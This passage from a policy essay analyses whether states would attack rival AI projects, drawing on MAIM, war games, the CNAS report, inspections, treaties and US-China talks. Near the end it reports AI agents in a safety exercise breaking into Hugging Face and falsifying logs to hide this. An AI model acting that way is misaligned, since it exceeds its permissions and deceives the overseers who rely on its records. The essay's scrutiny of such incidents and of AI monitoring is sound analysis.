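Fearon's argument is strong for AI systems that speed up ordinary military research, since the defender can use similar systems and needs only a few of its weapons to survive. It is weaker if only one side has a system that far surpasses human scientists, because nobody can list the methods such a system might find. A government planning for the next few years would therefore have more reason to rely on Fearon than one planning for AI that has completed recursive self-improvement.

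A leader need not settle the question to be influenced by it. The earlier model gave a strike threshold of 63% for a government sure of its deterrent (a loss of 40) and 25% for one that expected to lose it (a loss of 100). Partial doubt puts the threshold in between:

| Chance that the rival's AI would cancel retaliation | Expected loss | Strike threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 40 | 63% |
| 10% | 46 | 54% |
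| 50% | 70 | 36% |
| 100% | 100 | 25% |

Small doubts about the deterrent make little difference to the threshold here, while large ones cut it by almost half or more. But if a government rated the loss of its deterrent at 1,000, even a 10% chance of losing it would lower the threshold to about 18%.

The threat AI poses to nuclear retaliation also lies in the future, so a preventive strike would happen while both sides' nuclear weapons still worked. The attacker would have to risk nuclear war now to avoid a possible loss of protection later. This is probably the main reason to expect restraint even from a government that thinks Fearon is wrong.

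### The case for racing is also a case for attacking

Some Americans argue that the United States must build superintelligence first because whoever has it will dominate everyone else. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) accept the argument's premises to see where they lead. They assume that superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage, and that governments know this, are rational, and care most about their own survival.

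An American AI project would give the US a decisive advantage only if it improved military capability too fast for rivals to match. But a rival that expected this would consider the project a threat to its existence. Katzke and Futerman think the rival might then make a limited attack with cyberweapons, conventional weapons or even tactical nuclear weapons, hoping to erase the American lead without starting a full-scale war.

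They find only three ways in which a state could race without a serious risk of war:

- Its rivals might not understand what superintelligence means. But then they would not be racing, and the fear of losing to them would no longer be a reason to race.
- The state might keep its project secret, which is unlikely at the necessary scale.
- Its rivals might think they had a good chance of winning. But this requires a close race, with no time to spare for safety.

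Good security can strengthen the motive to attack, because a rival that can no longer steal the leader's models may have no other way to close the gap. It might also mean moving the work to a few heavily guarded sites, which would be easier to destroy all at once.

Katzke and Futerman give an example of a government that decides to race despite seeing a 10% chance of losing control of its own superintelligence. It races because it sees a 20% chance that China will build one if it holds back, which it considers equally bad. Their argument about war adds another risk to racing. If racing also carried a 15% chance of an equally disastrous war, the combined risk would be 23.5%, and holding back would be safer.

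They conclude that states face a trust dilemma, in which each prefers to hold back as long as the other does. Their illustrative payoffs, read as their text describes them, are 10 for each state if both hold back, 2 for a state that races alone, 1 for each if both race, and 0 for a state that holds back while the other races. With these payoffs, a state should hold back if it thinks its rival is more than about 11% likely to do the same. This result depends heavily on the payoff for racing alone. If that were 9, the threshold would be 50%, and if it were more than 10, each state would do better to race whatever the other did.

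The argument works well against anyone who wants to race for dominance and expects rivals to do nothing. It is less effective against more moderate views. A government might think that AI leadership is valuable but not decisive. It would then have a reason to compete, and its rival would have little reason to start a war. The problem with the unaware rival is also not a full contradiction, because a government could race now out of fear that its rival will soon become aware.

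### Reasons for doubt and reasons for worry

Katzke and Futerman show what governments would do if they held certain beliefs and acted on them consistently. Rendall and colleagues ask whether real governments would behave this way, and begin with reasons for doubt. Superintelligence is still theoretical, and policymakers with no experience of it are likely to dismiss it as science fiction. Cyberattacks might not be enough to stop a rival's programme, as earlier critics of MAIM also argued. And it is hard to imagine China or the United States going to war with a nuclear power to stop an activity that looks harmless from outside.

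The same scholars also see reasons for worry. They point to the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, when the United States risked nuclear war to make the Soviet Union remove its missiles from Cuba. States might take a similar risk to keep a rival from gaining a decisive advantage, especially if the rival's AI systems were clearly already improving themselves rapidly.

The Cuban missile crisis supports the claim that leaders will sometimes accept a terrible risk. President Kennedy reportedly put the chance of war at between one in three and even. But he had clear photographs of the missile sites, and he chose a naval blockade over an air strike, then made a deal. A recursion would leave nothing as easy to photograph or blockade. Leaders would therefore be less likely to agree to act, but they would also lack some of the options that let Kennedy avoid an attack.

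A race could also make war more likely in other ways. Rendall and colleagues expect governments to disagree about the balance of power, and two states may go to war if each thinks it will probably win. A state might also enter a crisis without knowing that an enemy had already compromised its computers.

Their most concrete worry is Taiwan, which produces a large share of the world's advanced chips and which China claims. An AI race would make that dispute more dangerous. Once a war over Taiwan had begun, attacking data centres would add much less harm than it would in peacetime. In the simple model, a missile attack that costs 60 in peacetime has a threshold of 75%. If it cost only an extra 10 during a war, the threshold would be 12.5%. Governments that would never start a war over AI might therefore attack AI facilities during a war already under way, as Iran did in 2026.

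Rendall and colleagues doubt that China is currently racing to superintelligence. They find that it neither talks nor behaves in public as if it were trying to beat the United States to it, and they quote Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh's conclusion that the story of such a race is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". They add that American policy has not been consistent with a race either, since Washington has repeatedly loosened controls on exporting advanced chips, including Nvidia's H200, to China.

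If they are right, the motive to attack China's programme rests partly on the mistaken belief that China is racing. But they fear the belief could become true, because China may feel compelled to race if enough Americans say it already is. They quote President Trump's claim that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" A slogan is weak evidence of what a president would do in a crisis, but foreign governments still have to interpret it.

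### What people recommend in exercises

No government has faced this decision, so researchers have asked people to act it out. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six runs of a RAND exercise called Two Moonshots. Participants advised the US president in a meeting led by a simulated national security adviser. They first received intelligence that the Chinese Communist Party had decided to spend $200 billion on a programme to reach AGI within 12 months. In the second turn, a leading American company asked for government support after passing a performance threshold that it claimed was AGI.

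The participants drew different conclusions from the same facts. Those who thought the first state to reach AGI would gain a lasting advantage favoured more aggressive responses, which would require the government to bypass its usual procedures. Those who worried more about falling behind than about threats to humanity recommended slowing China down or speeding up the United States. Those who emphasized safety were willing to give up some American advantage in exchange for an understanding with China.

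This fits Burdette and Demelash's argument that beliefs about AGI drive the motive for prevention. It also illustrates how a hair-trigger posture could develop, since the participants most convinced of the danger were the most willing to skip procedures that might expose a mistake. However, a "more aggressive" response in this exercise could fall short of an attack. Participants considered options that could weaken stability between the two countries, but they also often argued for more investment and looser energy regulations.

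The exercise cannot establish that the beliefs caused the recommendations. People who already favoured a tough policy towards China may have been quicker to accept that AGI would bring a lasting advantage. To test whether the beliefs had an effect, researchers would have to randomly assign different intelligence reports about AGI to similar groups and compare their recommendations.

Other war games have been more violent. Katzke and Futerman cite a 2024 paper by Ross Gruetzemacher and colleagues on a game about AI races, in which states that were behind regularly ended up in direct military conflict. Gruetzemacher and colleagues expect that if no treaty protects the independence of a state that is behind, it will feel justified in attacking because it could see the leader's deployment of a radically transformative AI as an existential threat.

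This result seems to contradict Burdette and Demelash, who thought the leader was more likely to attack. One explanation is that players know the transformative technology is coming, because the game is about it. Burdette and Demelash consider it uncertain whether states would believe this, and a real cabinet could spend months arguing over whether to trust its own analysts.

Role-play can reveal options and misunderstandings that planners have overlooked. For example, it may turn out that nobody in the room knows who has the authority to check a company's claim to have built AGI. But role-play is a poor way to estimate the probability of war. If none of six independent runs had ended in an attack, the true rate could still be as high as 39% at the usual 95% confidence level. The runs may also not be independent if the organizers recruit similar people each time.

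Players also do not have to answer to voters or lose soldiers, and they know the game will end in a few hours, so they may experiment with force more readily than real leaders would. In Two Moonshots, all the participants advised the American side and China's decision was scripted, so the exercise could not show whether fear on one side would have increased fear on the other.

### What people now say in public

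Discussion of an attack on Chinese data centres reached a wider audience on 27 August 2026, when the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, published *Superpowers and AGI*. Its lead author, Jacob Stokes, is a former White House official. *Superpowers and AGI* studies how AGI could affect competition between the United States and China if it emerged, but does not try to judge whether or when it will.

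Much of the coverage was less careful. TechRadar's *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI* claimed that the report treated AGI as inevitable and said the United States should try sabotage if China got ahead. *Съветник на Обама*, from the Bulgarian news site Dir.bg, described sabotage as an option for Washington rather than a recommendation.

Stokes suggests that cyberattacks on AGI systems might not provoke large-scale retaliation. He says the final option, physical attack, "would be the most dangerous and carry the most escalation risk" (quoted in Azernews' *Former Obama-era official urges US to prepare extreme measures*). According to Dir.bg, he also warns that bombing would cross a threshold the United States and China have never crossed, and wants policymakers to think about such situations in advance, as their predecessors did with nuclear weapons.

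He advises American agencies to work out what intelligence they would need to justify such measures. This could make a strike less likely if the agencies found they could not collect good enough evidence, or more likely if officials under pressure treated a list of indicators as permission to attack once enough of them had appeared.

The Chinese newspaper Global Times called the report "highly inflammatory" and said that talk of attacking civilian infrastructure was indistinguishable from terrorism. It pointed out that both countries have nuclear weapons, and warned that the global digital order would collapse if any country's supercomputers or power grids could become a "strategic threat". It also complained about the report raising the idea of a "preemptive strike", although an attack to keep China from reaching AGI would be preventive rather than preemptive.

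Neither text is government policy. CNAS can publish options that no administration has adopted, and the Global Times commentary is not an official statement, though the newspaper belongs to the Communist Party's main newspaper group. Even Global Times suggests only that the ideas could later enter American policy, because people move between CNAS and the government.

A foreign intelligence service should treat the CNAS report as weak evidence of American intentions, because American think tanks discuss many policies that nobody adopts. Suppose such a report had a 60% chance of appearing if Washington were planning strikes and a 40% chance if it were not. A Chinese analyst who initially put the probability of such planning at 10% should raise it to about 14%. Budgets, orders to military units or attempts to break into data-centre control systems would be much stronger evidence.

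Officials might not make such allowances, particularly if they know a report like this only from headlines. An official who took it as proof of a plan might start protecting China's data centres, and building such protection can prompt a rival to attack before it is finished.

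## What could make it safer to wait?

A government has reason to wait if it doubts that a threat is real, could bear the loss if the threat proved real, would suffer heavily for attacking, or expects to be able to attack just as well later. In his chapter for the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Karl Mueller considers how to avert an attack on an AGI project. Its owner can protect the project so that an attack would probably fail, threaten to retaliate, or offer the rival something, such as shared technology, that makes peace more attractive. Better evidence and more time can also help.

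Suppose a government thinks there is a 50% chance that a rival's project is a real threat, which would cause a loss of 100 if nobody stopped it. A strike would itself mean a loss of 20 for the government. It has an 80% chance of working now, but only a 50% chance if the government waits to learn the truth. In the closing-window model, the strike threshold is 40%, which is below the government's 50% estimate, so the government attacks. The table changes one of these numbers at a time.

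| Change | Probability of a threat | Strike threshold | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 40% | Strike |
| Inspectors find reassuring evidence | 30% | 40% | Wait |
| The feared loss falls from 100 to 60 | 50% | 53% | Wait |
| The cost of a strike rises from 20 to 40 | 50% | 57% | Wait |
| A later strike's chance of working rises from 50% to 70% | 50% | 67% | Wait |

Any one of these changes would be enough here. Real proposals are harder to judge because most change several of the numbers at once, and some give the government reasons both to wait and to strike.

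### What inspectors learn

In the earlier example of a single warning sign, 8 of the 26 alarms were real recursions and 18 were harmless projects, so the chance of a recursion after an alarm was 31%. Suppose inspectors then visit each site, and they recognize 90% of real recursions but wrongly flag 5% of harmless projects. They would clear about 17 of the 18 harmless projects. A clean report would lower the government's estimate from 31% to about 4%, and a report of a recursion would raise it to 89%.

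Inspectors might not be able to judge AI projects accurately. In another chapter of the same collection, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe place AI in a "dead zone" for arms control. Nuclear technology has its own visible facilities, but civilian and military AI are closely intertwined and often work the same way. To tell them apart, inspectors would need access to a state's military and economic secrets.

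Inspectors' access could also help an attacker. Satellites can already show where a large data centre is, but inspectors might learn which halls hold the most important chips, how the cooling works and what software controls it. If this information raised a strike's chance of working from 40% to 80%, the threshold for striking would fall from 50% to 25% for a government with no later chance to act.

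This may not matter much while the inspections continue, since a clean report keeps the estimated threat at about 4%. The danger comes if the inspected state sends the inspectors home, because its rival stops receiving reports but keeps what it learned about the site. If the rival's estimate then returns to 31%, it will attack, although it would have waited at the same estimate before the first inspection. States have some reason to fear that inspections will be misused in this way. In January 1999, American officials acknowledged that US spies had worked under cover of the UN weapons inspections in Iraq. American and British aircraft had bombed the country weeks earlier.

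In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang propose having an AI system examine code and commands inside a data centre and report only whether the facility is creating new destabilizing models. Human inspectors cannot do this as easily, because they might notice or leak secrets. The paper calls the idea speculative but increasingly plausible.

An AI inspector would need deep access to the project. If one side built the inspector, the other would have to make sure that it contained no hidden means of spying or sabotage. Both sides would also have to agree on what makes a model destabilizing, or the inspector would have nothing definite to look for.

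The paper also recommends mutual observation similar to that under the Open Skies Treaty, which let its members fly unarmed aircraft over one another's territory to check for hidden military deployments. Such observation would give a saboteur little useful information, but it also wouldn't show much about what the chips are doing. It might be most useful for confirming that a state has no large undeclared sites, with closer inspection used for the declared ones.

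Vaynman and Volpe instead propose changing what inspectors have to look for. An "AI cartel" of leading states and companies would make military AI visibly different from civilian AI, for example through separate hardware or watermarks that outsiders could check. Companies might join to win government contracts or avoid being excluded from lucrative markets. Making the two kinds of AI distinguishable could keep a government from mistaking a customer-service system for a weapon. It would help less with an intelligence recursion, which a civilian company could start without military hardware.

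### Making an attack less destructive

Several of MAIM's other safety measures would limit the damage from an attack, but could also make one more likely. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang advise states to build large data centres in remote places, as the superpowers did with missile silos, so that an attack would not endanger cities. Fewer people would die, and the attacker could expect less blame and a milder response. If the attacker's loss from a missile attack fell from 60 to 40 as a result, the threshold for a government with no later chance to act would fall from 75% to 50%.

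Remote sites might still save lives. If they reduced deaths in an attack by 90% but made an attack twice as likely, the expected number of deaths would fall by 80%. But this calculation includes only deaths at the site. If the attack led to a wider war, the data centre's location would have little effect on the total number of deaths.

An agreed escalation ladder has a similar effect. If the victim can recognize a cyberattack on a cooling system as a limited response to an AI project, the attacker risks less by using the lower rungs. Sabotage would probably become more common, with each act less likely to escalate.

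Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang also mention joint off-switches, which states could use to halt a project together. If a government could count on stopping its rival's project at any time, its window to act would not close, and it could wait for proof. But each state would have to give a rival some power over its most valuable technology. Both would also need confidence that the switch would still work on an AI system far more capable than any that engineers had tested it on.

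### Protecting AI projects or leaving them exposed

Nuclear planners say a force can "ride out" an attack if enough of it survives to retaliate. Frelinger and Mueller borrow the term for their AGI Rideout strategy, which draws on the developments that stabilized the nuclear rivalry. They want the United States to make its AI ecosystem more resilient and to develop ways of countering an adversary's rapidly changing AI-enabled forces. Their goal is for the country to avoid disaster whatever course the race to AGI takes, and to keep its options open. They do not aim to win the race or slow it down.

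Each half of the strategy would give a different government less reason to strike first. Chinese leaders would have less to gain by attacking American AI if they expected it to survive. American leaders could leave China's project alone at less risk if they expected to be able to counter Chinese AI weapons. The United States could protect its AI and prepare these defences without a treaty or inspections. The defences are harder to rely on, because nobody can test them against weapons that do not exist yet.

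The MAIM proposal is nearly the opposite. *Superintelligence Strategy* compares hardened data centres to missile defences, which the superpowers limited in the ABM Treaty to preserve mutual vulnerability. If a state could protect its AI project from sabotage, the threat of sabotage would no longer restrain that state. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang expect even rumours of hardening to frighten rivals, so they want states to reach formal understandings not to harden their data centres.

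They also doubt that hardening would work. They estimate that an underground data centre would take three to five times as long to build as an ordinary one, and that such a project would cost several hundred billion dollars in total. Rivals could sabotage it during construction, and insiders and hackers would remain a danger after it opened.

In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr draws the opposite lesson from the Cold War, when neither side could expect a first strike to succeed. He recommends hiding, dispersing and hardening AI facilities, and adding active defences and spare capacity, so that nobody could expect to attack American AI and get away with it. On this view, hardening a data centre discourages a first strike, as missile submarines do, rather than encouraging one, as missile defences can.

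Both comparisons omit the possibility that a protected AI project might eventually disarm an attacker, if superintelligence is as powerful as MAIM's supporters fear. A hidden submarine can punish an attacker but cannot take away the attacker's own submarines. Suppose hardening cuts a strike's chance of working to 10%, and the attacker loses 20 by striking. If the rival's success would mean a loss of 100, an attack is never worthwhile, even if the threat is certain. If it would mean a loss of 1,000, an attack is worthwhile whenever the threat is more than 20% likely.

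This explains much of the disagreement. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang fear a rapid leap to a "strategic monopoly", which would make a protected project intolerable to everyone else. Mazarr expects superintelligence to emerge from "a thousand incremental steps" and at different speeds in different fields. Some advantages would take years to matter, because people would have to test the discoveries and manufacture the products. If he is right, a well-protected data centre poses little danger to a rival, and the greater danger is an exposed one that tempts somebody to start a war.

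Hardening slowly is also much less provocative than a crash programme, though it would come too late if a recursion were only two years away. Suppose a government needs a year to find out whether a project is dangerous, and hardening will eventually cut a strike's chance of working from 80% to 30%. If the owner finishes the work within that year, the government's threshold for striking now is 29%. If the owner spreads the work evenly over five years, a strike will still have a 70% chance of working after a year, and the threshold is 67%.

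A state could also begin by protecting things its rival has no reason to fear, such as hospitals, power grids and the communications of its nuclear forces. Mazarr's programme includes much of this. These protections would reduce what the state could lose to a rival's AI without making the state's own most advanced project harder to stop. Data centres are the difficult case, because the same chips can run both ordinary services and a recursion.

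### Promises not to attack

Mazarr's approach, which he calls Resilient Equilibrium, combines resilience with formal commitments by the United States and China not to attack each other's AI progress, cooperation against shared dangers such as AI-assisted biological terrorism, and restraint in using new AI capabilities against others. The United States would also gather more intelligence about foreign AI and keep investing to avoid falling decisively behind.

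He accepts that the two countries trust each other too little for promises to be enough. A promise mainly increases what an attacker would lose by attacking, since breaking it would damage the attacker's reputation. If that loss rose from 20 to 25, the threshold in the first row of the table would rise only from 40% to about 45%. A promise could do more good by making the other state less afraid of sabotage, which would give it less reason to hide its work or rush to finish.

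Restraint in using AI might be more convincing than a pledge. If the United States developed a powerful new cyberweapon and did not use it to extract concessions, China would have some evidence of how the United States might use a larger advantage. The evidence would be limited, because a government planning to dominate others later would also have reason to behave well while it could still be stopped. Good behaviour therefore cannot fully solve the commitment problem.

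Mazarr's measures could also look threatening when combined. A Chinese analyst would see the United States investing heavily in AI, spying on Chinese laboratories and hardening its own data centres while promising not to attack. If the analyst expected a sudden breakthrough, these steps would look much like preparation for it. The approach therefore works best if both governments share Mazarr's belief that progress will be gradual. He expects them to reach this view on their own, but acknowledges that a single clear threshold on the way to superintelligence could change their minds.

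### Force under shared rules

Some researchers at MIRI would have states ban superintelligence together, and attack a project only as a last resort. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, set out a draft treaty for a coalition led by the United States and China. Its main limits concern the total number of calculations used to train a model:

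- Above 10²⁴ calculations, training is illegal. DeepSeek's R1 used about four times that many.
- Between 10²² and 10²⁴, developers need the coalition's approval and must accept monitoring.
- Below 10²², they are free to train what they like.

Under the draft treaty, nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored facility. The treaty would also restrict research that could lead to superintelligence or make violations harder to detect. Members would enforce it with export controls, sanctions and visa bans. If these failed, members could disrupt a forbidden project under provisions the draft calls Protective Actions.

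Such low limits could give governments a great deal of time. If each H100 performs 500 trillion calculations a second in practice, someone with 16 hidden chips would need about four years to reach 10²⁴ calculations. A government that suspected a small secret project could safely spend months investigating it.

A state could also break the treaty openly. If it expelled the inspectors from a facility with 100,000 such chips, it could pass 10²⁴ calculations in under six hours. If a dangerous model needed 10²⁷, the state could get there in less than eight months. Other governments would know about the breach at once, but they would again have limited time to act. An attack would be more likely to work, though, because the treaty would have gathered the chips in known places. Better algorithms would shorten the time available by reducing the number of calculations a dangerous model needed. Scher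 and colleagues recognize that advances in AI could make the agreement less effective.

Requiring others to authorize an attack could prevent some mistakes. If two governments each had a 20% chance of wrongly concluding that a project was dangerous, and their errors were independent, both would be wrong only 4% of the time. Both would be wrong much more often if they relied on the same intelligence report.

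Authorization would also change how much an attacker loses by striking. Suppose an attacker loses 10 instead of 20 from an approved strike, because other states support it, but 40 from an unapproved one. With no later chance to act, the threshold for attacking falls from 25% to about 13% for an approved strike and rises to 50% for an unapproved one. Shared rules could discourage governments from attacking alone while making it easier for them to attack together.

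The United States and China would be the first members of the treaty's executive council. They might agree fairly easily to stop a project in a third country. But if one of them were suspected of a violation and both had to consent, the council could never approve an attack. The other country would have to act alone or accept the violation, as it would without a treaty.

Even a council that could decide would need time. If an attack had to come within six months of a breach and the council took two months to decide, the accuser would have to present its case within four. It might exaggerate weak evidence to get a vote in time, or attack without waiting for one. Collective authorization would shift the pressure from attacking early to accusing early. The low limits would reduce that pressure more, as long as inspectors could still check that members were complying.

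Scher and colleagues accept that governments do not yet have the political will for such a treaty. They also expect it to end the United States' lead in AI and to risk exposing secrets. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, considers any AI arms control treaty "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

### The US–China incident channel

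The two governments have so far agreed to talk. They held their first dialogue on AI during trade negotiations in the United States in September 2026, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). At a summit in Washington later that month, Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to set up a communication channel for AI incidents and to continue the dialogue. The White House said the dialogue would resume by November, as Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*.

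Events that summer had shown why a channel might be useful. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* reports that during a safety exercise, nearly 700 AI agents built with OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and falsified logs to hide their activity. Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. The researcher Christopher LaRoche pointed out that if agents like these got into sensitive Chinese or American infrastructure, it was unclear how one government could assure the other that it was not attacking.

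Suppose a government finds foreign AI agents in the computers that run its power grid, and thinks there is a 40% chance that the intrusion is deliberate. The other government would promptly report 70% of accidents and falsely report 10% of deliberate attacks as accidents. If a report arrives, the chance of a deliberate attack falls to about 9%. If none arrives, it rises to 67%. A channel for reporting accidents can therefore make silence more alarming, even when the other government is silent only because a company has not told it about an accident.

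Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA that both countries would first need rules requiring their main AI companies to report serious incidents. They would then need to agree on when to notify each other, and would probably need technical staff. 玉渊谭天's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a commentary from a social-media account linked to China's state broadcaster, calls for a common definition of major risks, deadlines for reporting and consequences for failing to report. By mid-November neither government had said who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

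After Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said they had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks included this. Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, reported only that Xi had called for the two countries to work together to keep AI under human control, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). The next day Trump announced that the two countries would create "joint guardrails" for AI. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports that he did not say what these would be or when they would apply.

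Human involvement could keep an automated system from starting a war over a false alarm, but it would not stop a president from ordering the sabotage of a data centre. It also would not help much if officers had only minutes to decide and simply accepted the machine's recommendation, a danger that Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council raised with VOA.

The two governments scheduled the next round of the dialogue for 27 November, according to United Daily News' *中美人工智慧對話 登場*. It is unclear whether that meeting took place.

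Bessent had said on 10 November that he expected the two sides to share ways of testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). In *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么*, published by the Chinese business outlet Caixin, Gilad Abiri (2026) proposed that they next discuss what developers must do before releasing a system. Either step could make AI products safer, but a rival worried about a decisive advantage would learn little from rules about releases, because a company could start a recursion with a model it never released.

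The announced terms also do not require either country to give notice of a large training run. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1988 to notify each other at least a day before test launches of long-range missiles, so that neither would mistake a test for an attack. If countries gave similar notice of training runs, they could explain a sudden rise in computing before it caused alarm, but a saboteur would also know when to act.
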